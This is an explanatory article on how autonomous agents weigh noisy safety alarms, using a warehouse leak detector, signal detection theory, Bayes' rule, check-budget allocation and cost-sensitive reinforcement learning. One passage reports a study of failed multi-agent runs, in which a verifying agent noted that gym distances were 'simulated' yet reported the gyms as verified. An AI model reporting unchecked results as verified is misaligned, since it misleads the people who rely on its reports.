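# How autonomous agents learn to discount noisy safety alarms

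## Alarms, false alarms and agents with too few checks

An autonomous agent is software or a robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. To operate safely, it relies partly on alarms, which are signals that a hazard may be present. Alarms can come from sensors, software monitors or people who notice something odd. Many alarms are false, and checking them takes time, money or computation, so an agent with limited resources has to choose which ones to investigate. Over time it may discount alarms, giving them less weight in its decisions or even ignoring them. Discounting is often sensible, but it sometimes leads the agent to ignore a true alarm.

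### What an agent is

*Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces AI agents back to 1950s programs such as the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. A current definition, from the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, is that an AI agent senses its surroundings, acts on them with some independence, and uses tools when its goal requires them. A control system for a chemical warehouse would meet this definition if it could reorder stock, open vents and send a robot down an aisle without prior approval.

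Many recent agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. *Sapien* (2026) describes how such a model becomes an agent. The model gets tools, which are functions that fetch information or change something in the world, and a control program called the harness runs it in a loop. At each step, the harness gives the model the task and a record of everything so far, the model selects the next tool, and the harness runs that tool and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model decides that the task is complete. If a user asks for a bank transfer described in an earlier email, the agent might search the mailbox, read the message and then make the transfer. An alarm usually reaches this kind of agent as a few more lines in the record, and investigating it takes extra steps of the loop.

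Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent tries actions, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Nobody has to show the agent the correct action. A warehouse agent might lose one point for every inspection and a hundred for every leak it fails to stop. After thousands of simulated shifts, it would tend towards the habits that lost the fewest points. Developers train language models this way too, so a language-model agent can also be a product of reinforcement learning.

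### One leak detector, 10,000 readings

Suppose the warehouse agent has a detector that measures vapour in the air and sounds when a reading passes a threshold. Each reading has one of four outcomes. If there is a leak, the detector either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). If there is no leak, it either sounds (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct silence). If an engineer lowers the threshold, the detector will catch more leaks, but it will also sound more often at a splash of cleaning fluid. Any threshold low enough to catch leaks will also produce some false alarms.

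Two numbers describe how good the detector is. The hit rate is the share of real hazards that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe readings that set it off. This detector is a decent one, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Leaks are rare: 10 in 10,000 readings, which makes the base rate, the frequency of the hazard among all readings, 0.1%. On average the 10,000 readings divide up like this:

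| | Leak | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector sounds | 9.5 hits | 499.5 false alarms | 509 |
| Detector stays silent | 0.5 misses | 9,490.5 correct silences | 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

So the detector sounds about 509 times, and about 9.5 of those alarms are true. The other 499.5 are false alarms, which make up 5% of the 9,990 safe readings (the false-alarm rate) but about 98% of all alarms.

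The share of alarms that are false is easily confused with the share of safe occasions that set off an alarm, partly because "false alarm rate" is used for both. *False alarms and close calls*, an article about American weather warnings, gives a national "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for tornado warnings in 2003. This means that about three in four warnings were false, not that forecasters issued a warning on 76% of the occasions when no tornado was coming. The same researchers later published a correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009). Forecasters have a practical reason for using the first measure, since the second would require someone to decide how to count the occasions when no tornado was coming.

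For an agent that has just heard an alarm, the useful figure is precision, the share of alarms that are true (just under 2% in the warehouse). Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that a detector with a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate can still have very low precision if the hazard is rare. They also assume that human operators get a feel for precision from experience, but not for the detector's hit rate or false-alarm rate. That seems right, because operators remember the trips that came to nothing but don't count the 9,490 times the siren rightly stayed quiet.

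### Why the agent cannot check everything

To check an alarm, the agent finds out whether it is true and acts if it is. In the warehouse, each check counts as a loss of 1 unit and each unchecked leak as a loss of 100. If the agent checks all 509 alarms, it loses 509 units on checks and about 50 on the half a leak that the detector misses on average, for a total of about 559. If it ignores every alarm, it loses 1,000 units to the ten leaks. Checking every alarm is clearly better, even though nearly all of them are false.

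That comparison assumes that the agent can make 509 checks. If it can make only 100 and picks alarms at random, it will find about two of the ten leaks. It may have time for even fewer checks, because the robot that inspects an aisle also moves the stock. Manzey and colleagues make the same point about people, who can act on an alarm at once, ignore it, or compare it with other information first. Comparing usually takes time that other tasks also need.

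Control room operators are short of time. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a British-based body of chemical engineers, allows an operator about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant recover. Its target for normal running is therefore about one alarm every ten minutes. It gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, a rate that an operator cannot manage effectively.

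Real plants have far exceeded that. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* from HSE, the British safety regulator. *Alarm management*, from Human Factors 101, reports that in the last 11 minutes two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on. At ten minutes each, those alarms would have taken one person about 46 hours. This estimate is crude because one repair can clear many related alarms, but no plausible correction would reduce it to 11 minutes.

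An AI agent could read 275 messages almost at once, faster than a person could, but it can still run out of checks because reading an alarm is only the first step in checking it. The agent may then need someone or something to go to a warehouse aisle, or it may have to spend more steps and computation getting the answer from another computer system.

### Discounting, not noticing and switching off

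When an agent does not respond to an alarm, an outside observer cannot tell why. The agent may have noticed the alarm but given it little weight because similar alarms were so often false. This is discounting, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect in humans. (Alarm fatigue, a term best known from hospitals, is a slower or weaker response among people exposed to many alarms that need no action.) But the agent may never have noticed the alarm, or someone may have switched it off beforehand. The remedy depends on the cause, since a louder siren may help an operator who did not hear the last one but will do little for one who heard it and did not believe it.

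People can miss an alarm that they have every reason to trust. In *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015) asked student volunteers to judge whether a simulated aircraft could land and, in the same trials, to report a tone slightly higher in pitch than the usual one. When the landing decision was hard, the students missed more than 31% of these target tones. Mistrust cannot explain this, because the higher tone always called for a response and so was never a false alarm. Brain recordings also pointed to attention rather than mistrust. The early response to the sound held steady, while a later response that researchers link to attention shrank sharply. The usual explanation, which *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* also gives, is that a demanding task uses up most of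 a person's mental capacity and leaves little for an unexpected sound. The participants were sixteen students rather than airline pilots, and two tones of similar pitch are harder to tell apart than a siren is from silence, so the 31% should not be applied to real cockpits.

Language-model agents have a comparable weakness. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents encountered several kinds of tool fault. Their detection rate was 32 percentage points lower for a fault that produced no error message than for faults that produced one, and they missed the silent fault in 41% of trials.

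It is hard to tell whether an AI agent discounted a warning or never noticed it, but its logs offer some clues. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the full logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. For example, one agent responsible for verifying results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

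The 41 silent cases look like failures to notice, and the 19 look more like discounting. Neither label is certain, because a model can take something into account without writing it down, and the evidence could be any contrary observation or message, not only an alarm. Wang and colleagues also have no measure of how far human readers would agree with the annotations. An agent can also ignore a message without having learned to distrust it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In over 90% of attempts at one set of tasks, the agents saw the documentation for a command that would give them the answer, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. False alarms had not taught them to ignore it, though some may have avoided it because they considered it cheating.

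Switching an alarm off differs from ignoring one because it happens before the alarm is needed. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes an example from the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven people. According to the rig's chief electronics technician, it was standard practice to set certain gas detectors to "inhibited" so that false alarms would not wake sleeping crew members. The detectors still sent readings to the control panel, but no alarm sounded. He testified that the alarm system had been disabled for a year and that he had complained about it repeatedly, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010).

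False alarms were the motive there, as they are for discounting. But a person who discounts an alarm still hears the next one and can reconsider, for instance if two detectors sound together. A silent detector removes that chance unless someone happens to be watching the panel. Process plants have a milder practice called shelving, which the IChemE Safety Centre defines as temporarily suppressing an alarm, with a safeguard such as a time limit to bring it back.

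Other gas alarms did reach the bridge of the Deepwater Horizon that night, and nobody shut down the main engines by hand. This may not have been discounting, because the Coast Guard's explanation is that the bridge crew had no training or procedures on when to use the emergency shutdown. People can hear an alarm, believe it and still not know what to do, which is presumably why HSE wants every alarm to have a defined response.

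None of these explanations applies to the warehouse agent. It notices every alarm, nobody has switched off the detector, and it knows how to deal with a leak. But it also knows that about 500 of its 509 alarms will be false and that it may not have enough checks for all of them. When is it right for the agent to respond less?

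## What one alarm tells an agent

Whether the warehouse agent should respond less depends on how likely a leak is once the detector has sounded, and on how the effort of a check compares with the harm from a leak. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics from the 1940s about telling signals from background noise, combines these two factors. Its best-known graph came out of post-war work on radar and then spread to psychology, according to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025).

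### Two overlapping curves

There is always a little vapour in a warehouse. If engineers collected thousands of readings when nothing was leaking, most would lie near an average, with a few much lower or higher. The standard version of the theory assumes that these readings form a bell curve (a normal distribution). Readings taken during leaks would form a second bell curve, centred on a higher vapour level. The curves overlap because a splash of cleaning fluid can give off as much vapour as a small leak.

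The threshold is a vertical line through both curves, and the detector sounds for every reading to the right of it. The hit rate is the share of the area under the leak curve that lies to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate is the corresponding share for the safe curve.

The further apart the two curves are, the better the detector can separate leaks from safe readings. The distance between their averages is called d' ("d-prime") and is measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings spread. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a formula that needs only the two rates: d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For the leak detector, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(5%) is −1.645, so d' is 3.29, which is a large separation. With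 a d' of 1, a threshold halfway between the averages would catch only 69% of leaks and would sound at 31% of safe readings. With a d' of 0, the curves would coincide, and the alarm would be just as likely to sound at a safe reading as at a leak.

Moving the threshold changes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but not d'. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The table gives four points on the leak detector's curve, with thresholds in standard deviations above the average safe reading. As before, there are 10,000 readings and ten leaks, a check costs 1 unit, a missed leak costs 100, and the agent checks every alarm.

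| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Precision | Missed leaks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 98.9% | 15.9% | 1,595 | 0.6% | 0.1 | 1,606 |
| 1.645 (current) | 95% | 5% | 509 | 1.9% | 0.5 | 559 |
| 2.35 | 82.7% | 0.9% | 103 | 8.1% | 1.7 | 276 |
| 3.00 | 61.4% | 0.1% | 20 | 31% | 3.9 | 406 |

With the same sensor, misses can fall only if false alarms rise. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) makes this point about perception in general. In the extreme case, a detector that sounds at every reading catches every leak. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) compares this to calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also Rudolph the reindeer. A hit rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. For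 this reason, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which applies the same signal detection model to people who check automated work, holds the false-alarm rate constant.

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate together also help to show why an agent has started to miss hazards. The hit rate can fall because the agent has become worse at telling hazards from noise, which tends to raise the false-alarm rate, or because it now demands more evidence before it responds, which lowers the false-alarm rate. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) criticises research on lapses of attention for often measuring only the hit rate, which cannot distinguish these causes. An agent that discounts alarms is demanding more evidence, so it makes fewer wasted checks but also catches fewer leaks. Someone who counts only the wasted checks will see an improvement.

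### From an alarm to the chance of a leak

The hit rate is the chance of an alarm given a leak, and precision is the reverse, the chance of a leak given an alarm. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

precision = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + share of safe readings × false-alarm rate)

For the leak detector, the numerator is 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095, and the second term in the denominator is 0.999 × 0.05 = 0.04995. The precision is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.04995), or about 1.9%, which matches the 9.5 true alarms out of 509.

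Such an alarm raises the chance of a leak from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 54. Before the alarm, the odds of a leak were 1 to 999. The detector is 19 times as likely to sound when there is a leak as when there is none (95% against 5%), and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule in its odds form multiplies the original odds by the likelihood ratio, which gives 19 to 999. Silence divides the original odds by 19, which lowers the chance of a leak to about 1 in 19,000.

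The alarm is therefore informative even though it is almost always false, because the likelihood ratio depends on the detector, while precision also depends on how rare the hazard is. Similarly, car collisions are so rare that only a small share of collision warnings will be true, according to *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*.

### When a check is worth its cost

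Suppose the detector has just sounded. A check costs 1 unit whether or not there is a leak. If the agent does nothing, it loses 100 units with a probability equal to the precision, so its expected loss is 100 × precision. Checking is cheaper when 100 × precision is greater than 1, or in general when

precision > cost of a check / loss that the check would prevent

The right-hand side is the break-even precision, which is 1% here. The alarm's precision is 1.9%, so the agent should check. Each check uses 1 unit and avoids an expected loss of about 1.87 units, a net gain of 0.87 per alarm. Over 509 alarms this adds up to about 441 units, the difference between the totals for ignoring every alarm (1,000) and checking every alarm (559).

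An alarm can be worth responding to even if it is probably false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* warns that even when a good detector flags a user, the chance that the user is a hacker may not exceed 50%. That is correct, but 50% is the right threshold for responding only if a check costs half as much as the loss it prevents.

In medicine, treatment often prevents only part of the harm. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which an undetected disease has a loss of 95, a detected and treated one has a loss of 15, and an unneeded intervention has a loss of 5. The 15 includes the 5 for intervening, so treatment reduces the harm of the disease from 95 to 10. It therefore prevents a loss of 85, and the break-even point is 5/85, or about 6%. The break-even precision would also rise in a warehouse where the robot often arrived too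 late to stop a leak.

The leak alarm's precision is not far above break-even, and modest changes would make the alarm right to ignore. If a check cost 2 units, the break-even precision would be 2%, just above the alarm's precision. If leaks were half as common, precision would fall to about 0.94%, below the original break-even of 1%, even with the same detector. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the general point, in a discussion of how much evidence scientists should demand, that nobody can settle where a threshold should be without knowing the base rate.

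### Finding the best threshold

The 1.9% figure is an average over strong and weak readings. The current threshold is halfway between the two curves, where a leak and safe air are equally likely to produce the reading. A reading that only just sets off the alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance of a leak stays at 0.1%, a tenth of the break-even precision. A reading at the average for leaks has a likelihood ratio of about 224, which raises the chance to about 18%. The siren sounds the same for both readings, although only the second is worth checking.

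The best threshold is the reading at which a check only just pays. A break-even precision of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The agent starts from odds of 1 to 999, so the reading must multiply them by at least 999 × 1/99, or about 10. Meyer and Kuchar state the general formula:

required likelihood ratio = (chance of no hazard / chance of a hazard) × (extra cost of a false alarm over a correct silence / extra cost of a miss over a hit)

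In the warehouse, a false alarm costs 1 unit more than a correct silence. A miss costs 99 more than a hit, because the agent still pays for a check when it catches a leak. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (2025) shows the same answer graphically. The best threshold is where the two curves cross after each is scaled according to how often its category occurs and what a correct response to it earns.

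With a d' of 3.29, the likelihood ratio reaches 10 at a threshold of about 2.35. Setting the detector's threshold there cuts the number of alarms from about 509 to about 103 and raises missed leaks from 0.5 to about 1.7. The total loss falls from about 559 to about 276. Checking the 406 alarms that disappear would have added 406 units of loss and caught only about 1.2 leaks, which would have avoided roughly 123 units.

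The change helps even more if checks are scarce. An agent that can check only 100 alarms, chosen at random, finds about two of the ten leaks at the old threshold. At the new threshold, it can check nearly every alarm and finds about eight.

A safety engineer might object that missed leaks have more than tripled. That objection is fair if 100 units understates the harm a leak can do. If a leak did 10,000 units of harm, the required likelihood ratio would be about 0.1, and the threshold should be set lower than it is now, which would produce more alarms. The rarity of the event matters just as much. In a medical example from the National Academies, 10% of the people screened have the disease, and a false positive does a tenth as much harm as a true positive does good. The required ratio there is 0.9, compared with 10 for the leak detector.

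The best threshold also depends on the shape of the bell curves. The precision calculation used only the base rate and the two measured rates, but predicting what happens at a threshold of 2.35 requires assuming a shape for the far end of the safe curve, where there are few readings to learn from. If cleaning fluid occasionally produces very high readings, the real detector will give more than 103 alarms at that threshold, and the saving will be smaller.

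### Axelsson and the search for intruders

Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to intrusion detection systems, programs that search computer logs for signs of an attack. His example is a small network with a few dozen users and one security officer. The network produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, and treated every ten records as one event. That makes 100,000 events a day, so the base rate of intrusions is 2 in 100,000.

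If the system catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are true. If it catches 70% of intrusions, that share falls only to about 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms are true even if the system catches every intrusion. The share is this low even though each alarm multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 1,000. Axelsson concluded that a system's ability to suppress false alarms limits its usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does, and that the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1 in 100,000.

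In one review of published tests, several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Some systems that looked for known attack patterns came close to the required rate.

At 2% precision, the officer would check about 102 alarms a day to catch two intrusions. This is worthwhile if stopping one intrusion is worth more than 51 checks, so the arithmetic alone does not show that 2% is too low. Axelsson's requirement also depends on his claim that the officer would quickly learn to ignore every alarm if so few were real, even with enough time to investigate them all. He knew of no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

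He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports something similar from a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with about 415,000 events a day. Rules that matched single events against known patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1%. With a fixed limit on false alarms, making the simulated network ten times larger halved the share of attacks found.

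A system that combined weak signals from linked people and machines did much better, finding 65% of attacks with at most one false alarm a day. That is roughly the performance Axelsson asked for. But the simulation had unusually complete logs, and Canale treats the good results from it as best cases. On real logs from a single source, the systems found almost no attacks within the limit of one false alarm a day.

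### The designer's threshold and the responder's

So far the agent has checked every alarm, so the designer could choose a threshold as if the detector acted alone. In practice there are two thresholds in series. The designer chooses how much vapour sets off the alarm, and the agent chooses how much evidence it needs before it responds.

Suppose the designer tries to make the system safer by lowering the detector's threshold to 1.00, the first row of the table. The hit rate rises from 95% to 98.9%, but precision falls to 0.6%. That is below the break-even precision of 1%, so an agent that hears only the siren should now ignore every alarm. All ten leaks go unchecked, and the loss rises from 559 to 1,000. Ignoring the alarms is still the right choice, because checking all 1,595 of them would have led to an even larger loss. Once the hit rate passes about 97.7% and the false-alarm rate about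 9.7%, the agent should ignore every alarm, so a more sensitive detector prevents no leaks.

Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, give the example of a household smoke alarm. If it sounds at the faintest smoke, people might start to ignore it and respond to fewer fires than they would with a less sensitive alarm.

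The analysis behind this example comes from Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, who modelled an automatic monitor and a human operator as two detectors receiving partly related information. Designers usually chose the threshold that was best for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that a different threshold was best for the monitor and operator together, and that choosing one to suit the operator's workload could bring large gains. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), report from the same analysis that the pair may outperform the human alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. They add that designers tend to set thresholds low anyway, because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms.

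Much of the harm comes from giving the agent only an alarm instead of the reading behind it. If the warehouse agent could freely see the vapour level, it could apply its own threshold of 2.35 whatever the designer had chosen, and a lower alarm threshold would do little damage. Even without the reading, an agent may have other information, such as a camera in the aisle. It should then require less evidence from the camera after an alarm and more after silence. How much less or more depends on the detector's hit and false-alarm rates.

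Adding a second judge often helps only a little. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that a human and an alarm with a d' of 1 each can reach about 1.3 together. If the alarm's d' is 2 and the human's is 1, together they can reach at most about 2.06, a gain of only about 0.06 over the alarm alone. A human who trusts such an alarm too little can easily lose more than that gain.

Lowering an alarm's threshold can improve performance. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer a cursor while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. One version of the alert had equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and the other, with a lower threshold, had four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the second version, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. However, more than half of the encounters were real conflicts, so even the second alert was true about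 72% of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an alarm that is true 2% of the time.

The best threshold can also differ between responders. Gadala and colleagues had 47 people correct text with a simulated spell-checker that made mistakes. More able editors made 30% fewer errors on the easier passages when the checker was more sensitive, but the better setting changed with the editor's ability and the passage's difficulty. Letting users choose the setting may not solve this, because participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the one that worked better for them.

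People follow rules like the break-even rule only loosely, so a designer can use it to predict a responder's threshold only roughly. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, participants moved their thresholds in the right direction when hazards became rarer or errors had worse consequences, but usually not far enough. They gave good alarms too little weight and kept responding to alarms that had no connection with the hazard.

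## Dividing a limited number of checks among sensors

So far the warehouse agent has had only a leak sensor. Suppose it also has a temperature alarm, which warns that stored chemicals may be overheating, and a door alarm, which warns that a fire door may be open. The same robot investigates all three, and it has time for only 200 checks while the 10,000 leak readings come in.

### Ranking the alarms

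As before, the average loss a check prevents is the sensor's precision times the loss from ignoring a true alarm. A larger share of the two new sensors' alarms are true than of the leak detector's, but ignoring a true alarm from them causes a smaller loss.

| Sensor | Alarms | Precision | Loss if ignored | Average loss a check prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 509 | 1.9% | 100 | 1.87 |
| Temperature | 200 | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
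| Door | 300 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |

A check costs 1 unit, so all three sensors are above their break-even precision, and an agent with 1,009 checks would use every one. With only 200, it should rank the alarms by the loss a check prevents per unit of cost and check them in that order until the budget runs out. Temperature alarms rank first, and using all 200 checks on them prevents 400 units of loss. Using them all on leak alarms would prevent about 373 units, and on door alarms 300.

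The ranking works because replacing a lower-ranked check with a higher-ranked one improves the result. For example, if the agent checks a door alarm but not a temperature alarm, swapping the two prevents another 0.5 units without any extra checking. George Dantzig published this method in 1957 for filling a container with the most valuable mix of materials. The ranking can fail when checks differ in length and the agent cannot do part of one. With ten minutes left, a six-minute check that prevents 12 units has the highest value per minute, but two five-minute checks that prevent 9 units each would prevent more in total.

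A simpler rule that ranked alarms by severity alone would send the robot to the leaks, and one that ranked them by confidence alone would send it to the doors. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) criticises both rules in computer security, because ranking by severity can waste analysts' time on unreliable alerts, while ranking by confidence can give low priority to serious attacks that are hard to identify with certainty.

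Judging each alarm separately does not help either, because all 1,009 are worth a check. *A new perspective on classification* (2022) makes the same criticism of assigning fraud investigators with a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. It reports better results from training a model to rank cases while accounting for how many can be investigated. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, also defines the goal as ranking alerts so that analysts cover the most expected threat in the time they have. However, most of the studies it reviews measure classification because of limits in their data.

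### How a small difference leads to total neglect

Given the agent's figures, it is correct to give the leak detector none of the 200 checks, even though each one would prevent 1.87 units of loss at a cost of 1. Checking a leak alarm now means giving up a temperature check that would prevent 2.0 units, so the break-even precision for leaks rises from 1% to 2%, just above the detector's 1.9%.

The allocation doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two sensors. If a leak did 108 units of harm instead of 100, the leak detector would get all 200 checks and the temperature alarm would get none. When two sensors are this close, choosing the wrong one adds little harm, about 27 units here, but the danger is that the estimates are wrong.

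Suppose a leak actually causes a loss of 10,000 units. A leak check is then worth about 187 units, 93 times as much as a temperature check, and 200 leak checks would prevent about 37,300 units of loss. An agent that still put the loss from a leak at 100 units would send the robot to the temperature alarms and prevent only 400. Precision is fairly easy to estimate by counting how many checks found something. But few warehouses have had enough serious leaks to average the losses, so the estimated loss per leak, which decides the ranking, may be mostly guesswork.

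Similar neglect occurs in health programmes. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) studies how a planner with a fixed budget should repeatedly choose which of many changing cases to help. It warns that a case the planner sees as slightly less efficient "may never receive budget", even if it would benefit. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports that almost 50% of the cases were never selected under a standard ranking rule. It adds that patients without help may deteriorate until an intervention would do them little good, which lowers their rank further.

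### Unequal and overlapping checks

The ranking treated every leak alarm as worth 1.87 units. If the agent can see the vapour readings, it can check the leak alarms with the strongest readings first, so each check is worth less than the one before. It should check leak alarms until the next check is worth less than 2.0 units and then switch to temperature alarms. With the bell curves assumed earlier, about 60 leak alarms are worth more than that. Checking those and 140 temperature alarms prevents about 1,050 units of loss instead of 400 and catches seven or eight leaks instead of none.

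An agent also has to account for sensors that fail together. Suppose two copies of the leak detector in the same aisle both sound. If their errors are independent, each alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by 19, and the chance of a leak rises to about 27%. But if the same splashes of cleaning fluid always set off both, and both catch and miss the same leaks, the second alarm adds no information and the chance stays at 1.9%. An agent that wrongly assumed independence would rank the pair far above every temperature alarm instead of just below them.

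One trip can also check several alarms, so the agent should rank trips rather than individual alarms. If a leak alarm and a door alarm sound in the same aisle, a single trip to check both prevents 1.87 + 1.5 = 3.37 units of loss on average. That trip outranks a temperature check, although neither alarm would do so alone.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, present a program that selects which remembered facts an AI agent should verify before it acts. In their example, the agent can use a delivery address it stored sixty days ago for routine documents without checking it, but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. The program treats a check as worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does. It also evaluates pairs of checks, since two results together may change a decision that neither would change alone.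 In one test environment, it spent 33.9% less on verification than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither policy approved a harmful action.

They also prove that checking can become the wrong choice as the possible loss grows. Suppose closing a warehouse aisle prevents any harm there but loses 5 units, while a check loses 1 unit and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Ignoring a leak alarm is best if a leak would do less than about 94 units of harm, and checking is best between 94 and about 1,835. Above that, the agent should close the aisle without checking, because the risk is too high even if a check finds no leak. If checks never erred, checking would remain the best choice however large the loss.

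The timing of checks also matters. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib et al., 2026) simulates fraud alerts in Brazil's instant payment system, where a bank can hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the transfer goes through. Under one fixed rule, 52% of alerts expired this way. Matching analysts' shifts to the hours when alerts arrived cut that to 2% without adding working hours. Halving the team removed the advantage of a fixed rule over one that took queue length into account.

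### Agents that pay to measure

In these examples the agent knows every probability and loss. A branch of reinforcement learning studies whether agents can learn when to check. At each step the agent chooses an action and also whether to pay for a measurement. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, call the quantity it tries to maximise the costed return:

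costed return = discounted sum of (reward − measurement cost) over all steps

The discount makes later steps count for less. When the agent does not measure, it acts on its estimate of the situation. In the experiments, agents measured often at first and relied more on their estimates as these improved.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented in 2016, studied agents that incur a penalty each time they measure their reward. In the simplest version, the best strategy is to measure for a while and then stop for good, or never to measure if the penalty is high enough. An agent that considers only its next measurement tends to stop too early, because one more result rarely changes its decision, although several might.

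Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the penalty for each measurement taken by an agent balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent measured at every step when there was no penalty and at every other step at penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Raising the penalty above 0.1 made no further difference because the agent was designed to remember only its last measurement. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, warned that too strong an incentive to save measurements could lead an agent to stop measuring and fail at its task.

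*To Measure or Not* (Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis, 2025) showed how raising the price of measurements can affect an agent's choice among several sensors. Each week, the agent chose how much nitrogen to apply to a simulated field of Dutch winter wheat and which of six quantities to measure. One of the six was an uninformative random number. One unit of cost was worth roughly a kilogram of wheat.

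| Price per measurement | Measurements per season, all six quantities | Median yield (tonnes per hectare) | 95% interval for yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 144 | 7.86 | 6.92–9.40 |
| 10 for each | 11 | 7.59 | 6.88–8.98 |
| Realistic, 5 to 25 | 12 | 7.46 | 6.45–9.13 |
| 60 for each | 0.3 | 6.63 | 0.93–8.94 |

At a price of 10, the agent took about 93% fewer measurements but its median yield fell by only about 3%, so most of the free measurements had added little to the yield. At a price of 60, it almost never measured. Its median yield fell by 16%, and some harvests failed almost completely. The lack of measurements explains only part of this drop, because a fixed fertiliser schedule with no measurements had a median yield of 7.30. The agent had also failed to learn to work well without them.

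Under realistic prices, the agent made nearly nine in ten of its measurements with the two cheapest sensors, for leaf area and soil moisture. It measured soil nitrogen, which cost 20 units, only 0.3 times a season, barely more often than the random number. That may have been sensible, since the agent still produced slightly more wheat than the fixed schedule. But as in the warehouse, the agent rarely used an informative sensor because others were slightly better value.

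Measuring did not affect the crop in these wheat experiments. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where measuring does harm later. Its example is HeartSteps, a programme that encourages people to walk. HeartSteps can survey users to learn how committed they are to being active, but too many surveys make them less engaged. In simulations based on 42 participants, surveying every day worked best when surveys did no harm. When they did harm, either never surveying or learning when to survey could work best, depending on the sizes of the effects. In newer simulations of the same programme, *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) found that an agent that measured about half the time often did poorly when measuring caused delayed harm.

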